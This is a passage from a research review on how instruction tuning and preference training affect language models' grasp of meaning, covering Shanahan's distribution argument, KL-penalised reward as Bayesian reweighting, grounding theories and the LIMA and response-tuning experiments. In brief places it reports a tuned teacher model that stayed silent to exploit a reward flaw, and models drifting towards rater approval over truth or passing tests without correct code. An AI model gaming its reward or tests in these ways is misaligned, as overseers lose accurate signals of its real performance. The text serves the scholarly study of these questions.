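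Shanahan gives the example of Boris Frump, an imaginary politician whom some people revere and others revile. A base model might complete "Boris Frump is a" with high praise or a crude insult, each equally likely. If the raters in preference training favour neutral answers, the tuned model might continue with "well-known politician" instead. In Shanahan's view, tuning changes the question only a little, from which words are likely to come next to which likely words users and raters would also approve of.

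Shanahan supports this with two comparisons. He first compares a tuned model to a base model trained on a corpus to which raters and users have added enough text they like to outweigh the rest. He then imagines raters training a model from scratch. At first they see only random tokens, but occasionally a fragment such as "the cat" appears and they reward it. Longer phrases follow, then sentences. With enough raters and an absurd amount of time, the model would become about as capable as an ordinary base model. Shanahan concludes that what a model does depends less on how people produced it than on the model that resulted.

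Applied to meaning, the argument runs as follows:

1. A base model is a model of the distribution of tokens in human text.
2. Tuning changes which continuations are likely, so a tuned model is also a model of a distribution of tokens, one that a base model could have learned from a different corpus.
3. A model's grasp of meaning depends on its being a model of such a distribution, and not on which distribution it is.
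4. Therefore tuning leaves the model's grasp of meaning as it was.

Shanahan defended the first two premises and applied something like the third to belief. He argued that a sequence predictor has nothing outside the text to check its words against, and that tuning doesn't supply it. But he explicitly took no stand on meaning, so the conclusion about meaning goes beyond his paper. He also rejected the reading that a language model is "just" a next-token predictor and therefore can't have beliefs. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) explained that he had meant to ask when the word "belief" is appropriate, and that it becomes more appropriate as developers give a system cameras, tools or a body.

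### Adding text to the corpus

The second premise is true almost by construction for instruction tuning. Tuning keeps the same architecture and type of loss, and the network's next-token probabilities define a distribution of text whatever its weights are.

The augmented corpus is easy to work out for a single prompt. Suppose "Boris Frump is a" occurs 1,000 times in the corpus, followed 490 times by praise, 490 times by an insult and 20 times by something neutral. Adding 2,920 neutral continuations raises the neutral share from 2% to

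$$\frac{20 + 2{,}920}{1{,}000 + 2{,}920} = 75\%$$

Praise and insults each fall to 12.5% and remain equally common. In general, raising the share of one kind of continuation from $s$ to $t$ requires adding $N(t-s)/(1-t)$ continuations of that kind, where $N$ is the original total. A neutral share of 99% would require adding 97,000.

These numbers are far larger than anything in real tuning data. If Wei and colleagues had pooled FLAN's tuning data with its pretraining text and trained on both at once, the tuning data would have been about 0.01% of the total. Such a small addition would hardly affect predictions in contexts common on the web. It would dominate only in contexts that web text lacks, such as those containing the special tokens of a chat template. Shanahan allows for this by requiring enough added text to outweigh the rest. But his comparison then shows only that some corpus has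 the tuned model's distribution, which is true of any language model. It doesn't show that tuning has the same effects as training on that corpus.

### Preference training as reweighting

Preference training has no target text to add to a corpus, so the argument needs a different formal version. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, had supplied one earlier that year. For a fixed prompt, the objective from the background section is

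$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Since $r(y) = \beta \log e^{r(y)/\beta}$, the reward can move inside the logarithm:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

The denominator is almost a probability distribution, except that it doesn't sum to 1. Let $Z$ be its sum over all responses, and define $\pi^*(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta} / Z$. Then

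$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum.

In the Frump example, take the original shares as the reference probabilities, set $\beta$ to 1, and let raters give the neutral continuation a reward of 5 and the others 0:

| Continuation | Reference probability | Reward | Probability × $e^{r}$ | Optimal probability |
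|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| Insult | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| Neutral | 0.02 | 5 | 2.97 | 0.75 |

The result is nearly the same as with the augmented corpus. Praise and insults remain equally likely because they have the same reward. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), a study of how models respond to hints, likewise describes how rewarding a single answer adds $r/\beta$ to its log-odds and leaves the proportions among the others unchanged. The result depends heavily on the strength of the penalty, $\beta$. The neutral continuation would reach only 5% with $\beta = 5$ and 99.8% with $\beta = 0.5$.

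Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayesian updating. The reference model is the prior, and the evidence is that a response is acceptable. Subtracting 5 from every reward doesn't change the optimum, and it lets us treat $e^{r}$ as the probability of acceptance, which is 1 for the neutral continuation and 0.0067 for the others. If we draw 1,000 continuations from the reference model and keep each with its probability of acceptance, about 27 remain, and 20 of them are neutral, which is again 75%. On this reading, preference training produces the reference model's distribution conditional on acceptance, which gives Shanahan's modified question an exact meaning.

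### How real training departs from the formula

The formula describes a perfect optimum, but Korbak and colleagues point out that a real network may be unable to represent it. InstructGPT's objective had an extra term that rewarded the model for predicting pretraining text, so its optimum was somewhat different. Without the penalty, the optimum puts all its probability on the responses with the highest reward, even if the reference model almost never produced them. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026) note in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* that some recent methods for reinforcement learning on checkable tasks omit the penalty.

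Under the formula, a response with a reference probability of zero stays at zero whatever its reward. A network gives every token some probability, so the formula strictly rules out no response, but some responses are so improbable that training never samples them and so can't reward them. This may be why reinforcement learning often fits the distribution argument. Matrenok and colleagues describe earlier findings that such training makes a model more likely to solve a problem at the first attempt, but that its advantage over the original model often shrinks or reverses when both get many attempts. This suggests that training mostly concentrates probability on solutions the model could already find.

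"Slightly skewed" is a less apt description of the behaviour that can result, because a small divergence from human text can include behaviour that no human teacher would show. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) trained a language model to play a teacher, with a strict limit on its divergence from the base model. The teacher learned to say nothing, and the student stayed silent too, which exploited a flaw in the reward. Starting the silence was improbable under the base model, so it used up some of the permitted divergence. But once two characters have been silent for a while, more silence is likely, so continuing it used very little more.

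The reweighting form itself places almost no limit on what tuning can do. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, show that any tuned model $\pi_{\text{ft}}$ is the optimum for some reward:

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ft}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Substituting this into the formula gives back $\pi_{\text{ft}}$, whatever the tuning method and however much the model changed. A model that had learned a new skill would still be a reweighted base model, so calling tuning a reweighting doesn't settle whether the model learned anything.

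Mitchell and colleagues found evidence that the change in probabilities can be partly separated from the network that learned it. They subtracted the log probabilities of a small base model from those of its tuned version and added the difference to the log probabilities of a large base model. This achieved nearly 70% of the gain in factual accuracy that came from replacing a small tuned model with a large one. Much of the tuned models' knowledge apparently came from pretraining, and the small model's tuning was enough for the large model to use it. However, GPT-4 did most of the scoring, and the experiment compared only outputs.

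### One distribution, many networks

A distribution doesn't determine the internals of the network that computes it. Two programs could give identical answers when adding numbers below 1,000, even if one carries digits and the other looks up each answer in a table of a million sums. Blockhead, an imaginary machine from philosophy, holds a conversation in a similar way to the second program, by looking up stored replies. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) uses Blockhead to argue that good performance is not enough to establish competence, and that researchers also need evidence about how a model processes information. Shanahan similarly accepts that one could fully trust a language model's arguments only after finding a mechanism inside it that follows the rules of logic.

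The gap is a logical one. If grasping meaning involves having certain internal representations, then knowing that a model computes a distribution, or even which one, doesn't establish that it has them. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, worked out how much the distribution does determine. In the last step of a language model, the probability of token $y$ after context $x$ is

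$$p(y \mid x) \propto \exp\big(f(x) \cdot g(y)\big)$$

where $f(x)$ is the list of activations after the final layer and $g(y)$ is a list of weights for the token. Suppose two models assign exactly the same probabilities in every context, and their activations and weights vary in every available direction. Then the final activations of one are a linear transformation of the other's. This is a strong result, but it leaves the earlier layers open, where two models could still work differently.

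Nielsen and colleagues also proved that the result fails when the distributions are merely close. Suppose two models agree on the most likely next token in every context and are nearly certain of it, but the weights for "Paris" are similar to those for "Lyon" in one model and to those for "seven" in the other. This difference affects only the tiny probabilities of the less likely tokens. As all the weights grow larger, those probabilities and the divergence between the models shrink towards zero, but the models' final activations remain arranged differently. The researchers found a similar effect in trained image classifiers, which agreed on the labels but had dissimilar representations.

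*Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) compared models with the same architecture and the same, nearly optimal, pretraining loss, and found that some did better than others on later tasks. So two base models that predict text equally well may respond differently to the same tuning.

Unlike an arbitrary network with a suitable distribution, a tuned model starts from the base model's weights, and tuning usually changes those weights in small steps. Its internals therefore probably stay similar to the base model's in many respects. This is an empirical claim about how training works, and the distribution argument needs it as an extra premise.

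### Training in sequence and training on a mixture

In Shanahan's comparison, a base model learns from the old and new text together. Real tuning starts after the model has learned from the old text, and it adjusts the weights using only the new text unless developers mix in some of the old. The two procedures may produce different models, and several experiments have found that they do.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people and wrote a short biography of each, with a birthplace, an employer and four other facts. They trained small networks from scratch on all the biographies, together with questions and answers about half the people. The networks then answered 86.6% of questions about the other half correctly. When the researchers instead trained networks on the biographies first and added the questions only in a later tuning stage, the networks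 could recite the biographies but got most questions about the other half wrong, whatever the network size and tuning settings.

Probes suggested that after training on one fixed biography per person, the networks did not fully encode a fact at the person's name, so they could not retrieve it from a question that contained only the name. Varying the wording and order of the biographies led the networks to encode the facts at the name, and later tuning worked much better. Web text describes well-known people in many different ways, so the order of training probably matters less for them than for obscure facts.

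In *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*, Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) found the same effect in pretrained models with about 3 to 4 billion parameters. They trained each model on the same biographies and questions about 10,000 invented people, either in two stages or shuffled together. The models learned their training texts either way, but on questions about people who had only a biography in the training data, models given mixed training scored more than 38 percentage points higher. The researchers also compared the activations that a biography and a question produced for the same fact. For one attribute in a Llama model, these were similar enough to support recall for 76% of people after mixed training and 20% after training in stages.

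A language model can retain information about the order of its training data even when that information serves no purpose. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) tuned a billion-parameter model on six similar datasets, one after another. Each dataset contained facts about different people under made-up names. A probe could tell names in the first dataset from names in the last with over 90% accuracy, even for names that were not used to train the probe. Its accuracy was still about 63% after the model had trained for 30 more passes through all six datasets mixed together. When the researchers mixed the data from the start, the probe did no better than chance.

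The effect also appeared in GPT-3, a commercial model. When Ouyang and colleagues applied preference training to it, its scores fell on reading comprehension and on translation from French. Mixing in updates on pretraining text during this training greatly reduced the declines. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) used a reward model's scores throughout pretraining. The resulting models satisfied the preferences much better than models that first learned from ordinary text and got the feedback afterward.

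A defender of the distribution argument can correctly reply that each of these models still has some distribution, and that some corpus would match it. But that corpus can't be known in advance. Someone who has the pretraining text and the tuning data can't find out what the tuned model has learned just by adding them together.

### Inputs outside the tuning data

The instruction-tuning loss does not logically determine how a model behaves on inputs unlike the tuning data, as explained in the background section. How it actually behaves on them is an empirical question, and the answer depends partly on the base model.

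In the FLAN study, for example, Wei and colleagues applied the same kind of tuning to base models of five sizes and tested them on types of task left out of the tuning. The models with 68 and 137 billion parameters improved, while those with 8 billion or fewer got worse. Wei and colleagues suggest that learning the tuning tasks used up the smaller models' capacity. Whatever the reason, the same change in the training data had opposite effects on new tasks, so it can't by itself explain what the models learned.

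When Wei and colleagues removed the instructions and tuned on bare inputs and outputs, the large model did much worse on new tasks. Even with instructions, FLAN gained little on tasks that already looked like ordinary text, such as choosing how a sentence ends, and beat its base model on only three of seven such datasets. This favours the view that tuning mainly taught FLAN to recognise requests, since it helped most where the format of the request was the obstacle.

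InstructGPT generalised beyond the bulk of its tuning data. More than 96% of that data was in English and very little was about code, yet the model sometimes followed instructions in other languages and could answer questions about programs. GPT-3 could do these things too, but needed more careful prompting. A natural explanation is that pretraining had already linked requests in different languages, so tuning on one language affected the others. If so, the result depends on a property of the base model's representations, which is not part of the distribution argument.

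### When a new distribution means new meanings

The argument's third premise is that a model's grasp of meaning doesn't depend on which distribution it has learned. Suppose developers tuned a model on text in which "hot" and "cold" had been swapped throughout. Only the distribution would have changed, not the architecture or the loss. But "The soup is boiling" entails "The soup is hot" in the old text and "The soup is cold" in the new text. A model that learned the new distribution well would have learned different truth conditions for both words.

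One could reasonably reply that the tuned model has the same kind of grasp as before, but of a slightly different language. The conclusion therefore has two readings. The first is that tuning doesn't turn a model of text into something else, which the argument may support. The second is that the tuned model assigns each sentence the same truth conditions as before. The argument doesn't support this second claim, which is the one that experiments on entailment can test.

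The third premise would hold if meaning had nothing to do with distributions. Bender and Koller come close to this view, but they also think a base model has no grasp of meaning, so tuning would have none to preserve. Tuning could still add some if the raters checked responses against the world, a possibility researchers took up in 2023. If a distribution carries information about meaning, as the entailment theorems imply, then changing the distribution can change that information or make it harder to recover.

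Not every change in the distribution of text would change truth conditions. A corpus with more pessimists has a different distribution, but the truth conditions are the same if the pessimists use words as everyone else does. Truth conditions might change if people would write different sentences in a given situation. Tuning can make both kinds of change, because developers select responses for being correct and also for being polite, complete and free of repetition.

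## 2023: does human feedback connect a model's words to the world?

According to the distribution argument, tuning changes which texts are likely, but this does not explain why raters prefer some texts to others. For example, raters prefer "The capital of France is Paris" to "The capital of France is Lyon" because of a fact about France. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argued in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that training on such preferences can connect a model's internal states to the world in a way that predicting text does not obviously do.

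Their title adapts the name of the symbol grounding problem, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed in 1990. Someone who knows no Chinese and has only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary can look up any word, but will find only more Chinese words. Language models seem to be in the same position, except that they work with lists of numbers called vectors. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether these vectors can be about things in the world without a person interpreting them. They don't claim that models understand, believe or know anything.

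### Five kinds of grounding

Researchers use "grounding" for several different relations, and Coelho Mollo and Millière separate five of them:

| Kind of grounding | What it connects a representation of "dog" to |
|---|---|
| Referential | Dogs |
| Sensorimotor | Images, sounds and movements stored in the same system |
| Relational | Other words, such as "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | Another speaker's use of "dog", so that both mean the same thing |
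| Epistemic | Entries about dogs in a store of knowledge |

They argue that only referential grounding solves the problem. A stored image of a dog is itself a representation, so we would still need to explain why it is about dogs. The same is true of other words, other speakers' ideas and database entries.

Their revised version of June 2025 allows an exception for logical words such as "and", whose meaning may consist entirely of the inferences they permit. The artificial language Wu and colleagues used in 2022 contained only such words, so their network's success is weak evidence that text can ground a word like "dog".

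### Meaning as what a state was selected to track

Coelho Mollo and Millière explain reference using a family of theories called teleosemantics. According to these theories, a state represents something only if it carries information about that thing and has the function of doing so.

A representation must be able to be wrong, so carrying information is not enough to make something a representation. Smoke carries information about fire but can't misrepresent it. Functions make misrepresentation possible. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts, by pumping blood, helped animals survive and reproduce. Similarly, some neurons in the visual cortex respond to edges, and evolution preserved them because this helped animals see. If these neurons fire when there is no edge, as they do in some optical illusions, they misrepresent the scene. Learning can also select states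 in this way within an individual's lifetime.

Language models meet the information condition fairly easily, because people wrote the training text and what they wrote depends partly on what the world is like. This link is indirect, but so are many of the links between people's words and the world. Most people can talk about enriched uranium, for example, though they have never been near it. Base models and tuned models both have this link, so any difference between them has to come from selection.

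### Selection by human feedback

Pretraining selects for predicting the next token, and success at that depends only on the text. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this the model's proximate function. They argue that a model can also have an ultimate function, something it achieves by predicting tokens, and that this can depend on the world. Their example uses direct preference optimisation (DPO):

1. Developers start with a model that has been through pretraining and instruction tuning.
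2. Judges compare pairs of responses and choose the more truthful one, ignoring everything else.
3. DPO makes the chosen responses more likely and the rejected ones less likely.
4. Internal states that carry information about the world help to produce the chosen responses, so training strengthens them for that reason.
5. These states thereby acquire the function of carrying the information. When the model later produces a falsehood, they have failed at it.

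This argument doesn't require the model to be accurate, just as a heart that pumps badly still has the function of pumping, so occasional made-up answers are not an objection to it.

Coelho Mollo and Millière add in a footnote that the argument covers only domains where the judges attended to accuracy. This restriction may be severe, because the 33,000 prompts behind InstructGPT's rankings can have covered only a small part of what the model had read about. The new function might still extend to topics that no rater saw if the training strengthened a general process for retrieving facts. But if it strengthened separate states for separate topics, most of the model's vocabulary would not have acquired that function.

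### Raters reward what they approve of

Step 4 assumes that raters choose the true response, but they choose the one that seems true to them. Suppose raters compare 1,000 pairs, each with one true and one false response, and choose the true one 900 times. A network state that tracks the truth predicts their choice in 900 cases, while one that tracks what raters believe predicts it in all 1,000. If the network can learn either, training favours the state that tracks what raters believe.

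Preference training with a reward model adds another gap between a model's words and the world. Teaching slides from UT Austin describe the reward model as a cheap stand-in for human preference, and note that reinforcement learning optimises for whatever the reward model scores highly. Experiments in 2025 and 2026 measured drops in truthfulness when models were trained on feedback.

Even if raters were perfect, so that truth and approval always coincided, the history of selection would not show which of the two a state was selected to track. Teleosemantics has long faced the same problem with frogs. A frog snaps at small dark moving things, which in its habitat are mostly flies. A frog that snaps at a speck of dirt has made a mistake if evolution selected its visual states for detecting flies, but not if evolution selected them for detecting small dark moving things. Coelho Mollo and Millière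 regard such worries as misguided when a theory of content is meant to explain how a system works. But the choice between truth and approval matters to the explanation here, because it affects what one should expect the model to answer when raters believe a popular myth.

A defender could accept that the states track raters' beliefs and reply that those beliefs are also facts outside the text. That would preserve some connection to the world, but it would also mean that a model repeating the myth had correctly represented its subject, which is what raters think. For the model's words to be about uranium rather than opinions of uranium, some raters have to look things up. Developers could report how often raters do this during training.

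### Demonstrations and checkable tasks

Instruction tuning has no step in which anyone compares responses, but Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest in the revised version that it "could potentially" be enough on its own to connect a model's words to the world. They reason that following an instruction successfully often requires keeping track of the world. It often does, but the loss measures only how well the model predicts the response, even when that response is false.

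A better argument is that developers choose demonstrations because they are correct. Suppose questions have two possible answers, each right equally often. A model that can't tell which is right has an average loss of 0.69 on the answer. If web text gives the right answer 60% of the time, a model with a state that tracks the right answer can reduce its loss to 0.67, a gain of 0.02. If demonstrations are right 95% of the time, the same state reduces the loss to 0.20, a gain of 0.49. Instruction tuning would favour such a state about 25 times as strongly per answer, even though no one scores the model's outputs. Pretraining on equally accurate text would do the same, so this argument, much like the distribution argument, implies that instruction tuning differs from pretraining only in degree.

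It is also hard to draw a sharp line between demonstrations and preferences. Developers could take the pairs from the DPO example, discard the rejected responses and train the model to imitate the preferred ones. The judges and their reasons would be the same. DPO also learns from the rejected responses, which may make it more effective, but it isn't clear why only DPO should give the model's states a function that depends on the world.

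Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks removes the rater's opinion from the reward. When software runs a program the model has written, success depends on what the program does. This provides the connection between code and its results that Bender and Koller's imaginary Java learner lacked. A program can still pass its tests without being correct, so the model's internal states may track the tests rather than the task. Mathematics is a more doubtful case, because a correct proof is correct whatever the world is like. Checkable tasks offer a cleaner standard than human feedback, but they provide little feedback on claims about everyday subjects such as dogs or elections.

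Robots could extend that standard to physical objects. In SayCan, a 2022 system, a language model broke instructions into steps for a robot, but nobody trained the model on whether the robot succeeded. The robot's body therefore added nothing to the model's referential grounding, according to Coelho Mollo and Millière. In a 2026 blog post, also titled *The Vector Grounding Problem*, they contrast SayCan with newer systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training links perception and action to success. Training preserves at least some states in these systems because they help produce a particular result in the world.

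### Pretraining alone

The 2023 version of the argument relied mainly on reinforcement learning from human feedback. It also suggested that a model might acquire functions that depend on the world from examples in a prompt, and "perhaps" from pretraining on restricted material such as game records. The revision added a separate argument for pretraining, extended the argument about feedback to DPO, and counted helpfulness and harmlessness, as well as accuracy, as standards that depend on the world.

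The argument from pretraining is about efficiency. People can describe one situation in a huge number of ways. A network could memorise which words follow each description, or work out the situation and predict the words from that. The second method takes fewer parameters when there are many more descriptions than situations, so training tends to favour internal states that track situations.

Coelho Mollo and Millière cite Othello-GPT, a small network that other researchers trained only to predict moves in the board game Othello. Nobody gave it the rules or showed it a board, but its activations encoded whether each square was empty, the current player's or the opponent's. When researchers changed the activations to encode a different owner for a square, the predicted moves changed to match the altered board.

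This is good evidence that predicting text can produce an internal state that tracks something the text never mentions. But the moves in an Othello transcript fully determine the board position, and most facts about dogs or elections don't follow from the preceding text in this way. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that ordinary language is messier than a game and restrict their claim to limited domains.

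The abstract of the published version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), doesn't mention feedback and claims only that language models can meet the two conditions. But in the blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière still describe fine-tuning as their most straightforward case and pretraining as a more tentative one.

### Identical models with different meanings

The selection theory implies that two models with identical weights can differ in which of their states are grounded, a surprising consequence that the revised version accepts. Suppose one model goes through pretraining and preference training, while another goes through only pretraining and, by an extraordinary coincidence, ends up with the same weights. The two models have identical activations and give identical answers, but according to Coelho Mollo and Millière, the states that preference training grounded in the first are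 ungrounded in the second. A model whose weights came about entirely by chance would have no grounded states, although even brief tuning could begin to ground its states.

This contradicts the distribution argument, since the two models have the same distribution but their words differ in meaning. It also conflicts with Shanahan's view that the resulting model matters more than how people produced it, if that view applies to what a model's words mean as well as to what the model does.

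The drawback is that no test of the models' answers or activations could detect the difference. Lyre (2024), in *Understanding AI*, mentions a general version of this problem: if meaning depends on things outside a system, it may play no part in causing what the system does. A supporter of the selection theory could reply that the history explains why the model has useful states, as evolution explains why animals have hearts. But the history doesn't help to predict what either model will write next.

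### Meaning without tuning

Jumbly Grindrod, a philosopher at the University of Reading, thinks this kind of teleosemantics is the wrong theory to use here, because it explains how mental states get their meaning, whereas the question is whether a model uses words meaningfully. In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024), he also finds it odd that a "relatively marginal" procedure such as fine-tuning should decide the question, since pretraining is responsible for most of what impresses people about these models. GPT-3, for instance, beat earlier fine-tuned models on a range of tasks without any fine-tuning.

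Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that impressive output and grounded states can occur separately. Many simple animals have grounded states, and a complex system might produce impressive text without any. The reply succeeds if one accepts their theory, because on that theory a function depends on what training selected for, not on how much training there was. Grindrod's premise is also dated, since developers now rely much more on post-training.

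Grindrod also imagines a model trained on a sophisticated artificial language whose expressions refer to nothing. The model would predict that language well, so successful prediction can't be enough for reference. But the example doesn't show that a model trained on English lacks reference, because English text, unlike the artificial text, is causally linked to the world.

Grindrod proposes that a model's words get their meaning from the public language they belong to. He applies two theories of linguistic meaning. In Gareth Evans's account of names, some speakers know the person or thing named and keep the practice of using the name going, while others join in. A model can't play the first role, but it can still use the name meaningfully. In Ruth Millikan's account, words have functions of their own, which they acquired as speakers and hearers kept using them. If either account is right,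 "Paris" in a base model's output already refers to Paris without tuning.

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill had argued in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022) that reference isn't needed either. They hold that a concept gets its meaning from how it relates to other concepts. "Unicorn", for example, has a meaning although there are no unicorns. They conclude that to tell whether a model grasps meaning, one has to examine how its internal states relate to each other, and that its architecture, training data and objective can't settle the question. The distribution argument relies on inferring what tuning does to meaning from the kind of training involved, which on their view can't be done.

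Coelho Mollo and Millière object that many different networks of concepts could be equally coherent, so something other than coherence must determine which one fits our world. The same problem arose with the corpus in which replacing "cats" with "coconuts" preserved every entailment. Lyre sides with Piantadosi and Hill's more positive view of language models but still gives the world a role in meaning. He argues that grounding comes in degrees and has functional, social and causal dimensions, and that language models have some of each. If so, tuning could increase the grounding a model already has.

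*How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’* (Cojocariu, 2026), a more sceptical reply, agrees that referential grounding is the only relevant kind but maintains that the problem is unsolved. If so, nobody has yet shown that feedback, or any other form of tuning, connects a model's words to the world.

### What evidence could settle

These theories disagree about what meaning is, so they can disagree about a case even when all the facts about the model are known. Suppose again that developers tune a model on text with "hot" and "cold" swapped, and that it now writes "The soup is cold" about boiling soup. If words keep their public meaning, the model has written a false English sentence. If meaning is conceptual role, "cold" has taken over the role of "hot" and now means hot. On the selection theory, what "cold" means depends on what the tuning selected for, and the model's imitation of the swapped text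 may not settle that.

Each theory still leaves something to find out. Supporters of the selection theory need records of what raters checked and evidence about which states training strengthened. Supporters of conceptual role need to know whether tuning changes the relations between a model's representations, which researchers can measure. Tests of entailment provide evidence about those relations but don't settle what the words refer to.

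## 2023 to 2026: how little training is enough to make a model follow instructions

If a base model already has the knowledge and skills to answer questions, and tuning only makes answers more likely, then very little tuning should be enough. Several research groups tested this by removing first most of the examples, then the instructions, and finally the training itself.

### LIMA and the superficial alignment hypothesis

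The idea is usually called the superficial alignment hypothesis, the name Zhou, Liu and colleagues gave it in *LIMA* (2023). They proposed that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, while alignment, their word for tuning, teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". They reasoned that, if this is true, a small set of examples should be enough for tuning.

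In "LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" (2023), Zhou and colleagues tuned a Llama model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 examples, without preference training. They took 750 of the examples from online forums and how-to articles, wrote 200 themselves and adapted 50 from a collection of language tasks. The requests varied widely, but the responses all had the tone of a helpful assistant. The set came to about 750,000 tokens, compared with 246 million for FLAN.

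Crowd workers compared the tuned model, LIMA, with other chatbots on 300 new prompts. They rated LIMA's response equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. They preferred GPT-4's response in the other 57% of its comparisons. In a separate test on a smaller model, training on up to 16 times as many examples from one source didn't improve the responses, but training on better and more varied examples did. Adding 30 conversations to LIMA's training data raised the share of excellent replies in longer dialogues from 45% to 76%.

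During training, LIMA's responses improved while it became worse at predicting forum answers it had not trained on. The improvement therefore came from something other than a closer match to the distribution of such answers, which fits the distribution argument less well.

The hypothesis is easier to test than the distribution argument because it implies that tuning needs little data. It includes no claim about meaning, but if tuning adds almost no knowledge or ability, then tuning presumably adds little to the model's grasp of truth conditions either.

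### Learning what an answer looks like

Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, examined how much a model uses the instructions it trains on. They tuned a 770-million-parameter model on 756 tasks and tested it on 119 others. Each prompt normally contained a task definition and worked examples.

One experiment cut the task definitions down to a list of permitted answers, or removed them entirely where the answer was free text. A model trained and tested this way did almost as well as one with full definitions. Another experiment put wrong answers in the worked examples during tuning. This made almost no difference with up to 50 training items per task, and only a slight difference with 200.

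The format of the answers explains much of this. On classification tasks, the untuned model gave a permitted answer 27% of the time and the correct one 13% of the time. After tuning on a single item per task, these figures rose to 97% and 43%. Random guessing among the permitted answers scores 42.6%, so the model may have learned little beyond which answers were allowed. With 200 items per task, accuracy reached 52%, and format can't explain the further gain.

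Tests of entailment can have the same problem, because they usually require one of a few fixed labels. T0, which had seemed to improve on such tests, gave a permitted answer on only 65% of Kung and Peng's classification items. When they restricted it to the permitted answers, its score rose from 34% to 51%.

Kung and Peng's results don't show that tuned models ignore instructions in general. The prompts without definitions still contained two worked examples, from which a model could infer the task. When Kung and Peng removed the definitions at test time, Alpaca, a model with 7 billion parameters tuned on 52,000 varied instructions, lost almost 10 points on free-text tasks, so it was evidently using the definitions.

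### Where a tuned model departs from its base model

A more direct approach is to compare the token probabilities of the base and tuned models. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) generated a response from a tuned model by taking its most probable token at each position. They then gave the base model the same question and the response up to each position, and checked how it ranked the tuned model's next token.

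The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model ranked the chat model's chosen token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. Most of the remaining tokens related to style or caution, such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry". In an answer about a dog breed, the word "Chihuahua" and the figures for the breed's size were also the base model's first choices. The two models differed less towards the end of a response.

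This suggests that the facts in the responses came from pretraining, but the percentages make the two models look more alike than they are. The base model never had to start a response, since it always continued text the tuned model had written. If the models agreed independently at each position with probability 0.777, they would choose the same ten tokens in a row only 8% of the time. Some tokens also matter more than others, because changing a digit or adding "not" can make a true answer false.

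Lin and colleagues then tried to get the same behaviour without changing any weights. They gave base models a fixed 1,011-token prompt containing a description of a helpful assistant and three example answers. OpenAI models scored the responses from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness and accuracy. The base version of Mistral 7B averaged 4.63 with this prompt, compared with 4.44 for the official tuned version. The largest Llama 2 model also did slightly better with the prompt than after tuning (4.74 compared with 4.67), but the smallest did worse (4.33 compared with 4.47). Both the prompted and the tuned models they tested remained weak at mathematics and programming compared with OpenAI's.

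### Tuning on responses without instructions

Even three model answers show a base model how responses relate to requests. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, removed this information. In response tuning, as they call it, the model trains on the responses from LIMA's data and never sees the instructions. In the notation of the background section, the loss becomes

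$$L_{\text{response}} = -\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log P(C_j \mid C_1, \dots, C_{j-1})$$

Hewitt says in a blog post, also titled *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, that he expected this to produce a nonsense model and ran the experiment only to make sure.

A judge model compared the results with those of normal instruction tuning on the same data, correcting for the length of the responses. A win rate of 50% would mean the two were equally good. The table also includes one experiment that tuned models on a single type of task and another that used hand-written rules instead of training.

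| What Hewitt and colleagues added to the base model | Win rate, Llama-2-7B (%) | Win rate, OLMo-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| Tuning on responses alone | 43.3 | 43.7 |
| Tuning on school mathematics | 23.7 | 30.3 |
| Tuning on poems | 22.9 | 21.9 |
| Tuning on Python programs | 16.9 | 10.4 |
| Tuning on recipes | 14.6 | 21.5 |
| Tuning on chess games | 2.1 | 6.3 |
| Three hand-written rules | 24.4 | not tested |

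Response tuning can't teach a model which response belongs to which instruction, so the base model must already be able to match them. To test this, Hewitt and colleagues compared the probability a model gave to the correct response to an instruction with the probability it gave to the response to a random other instruction. If the instruction had no effect on these probabilities, the correct response would be more probable half the time. It was more probable 80.4% of the time for the Llama base model and 77.4% of the time for the instruction-tuned version. For OLMo, the figures were 74.5% and 74.3%.

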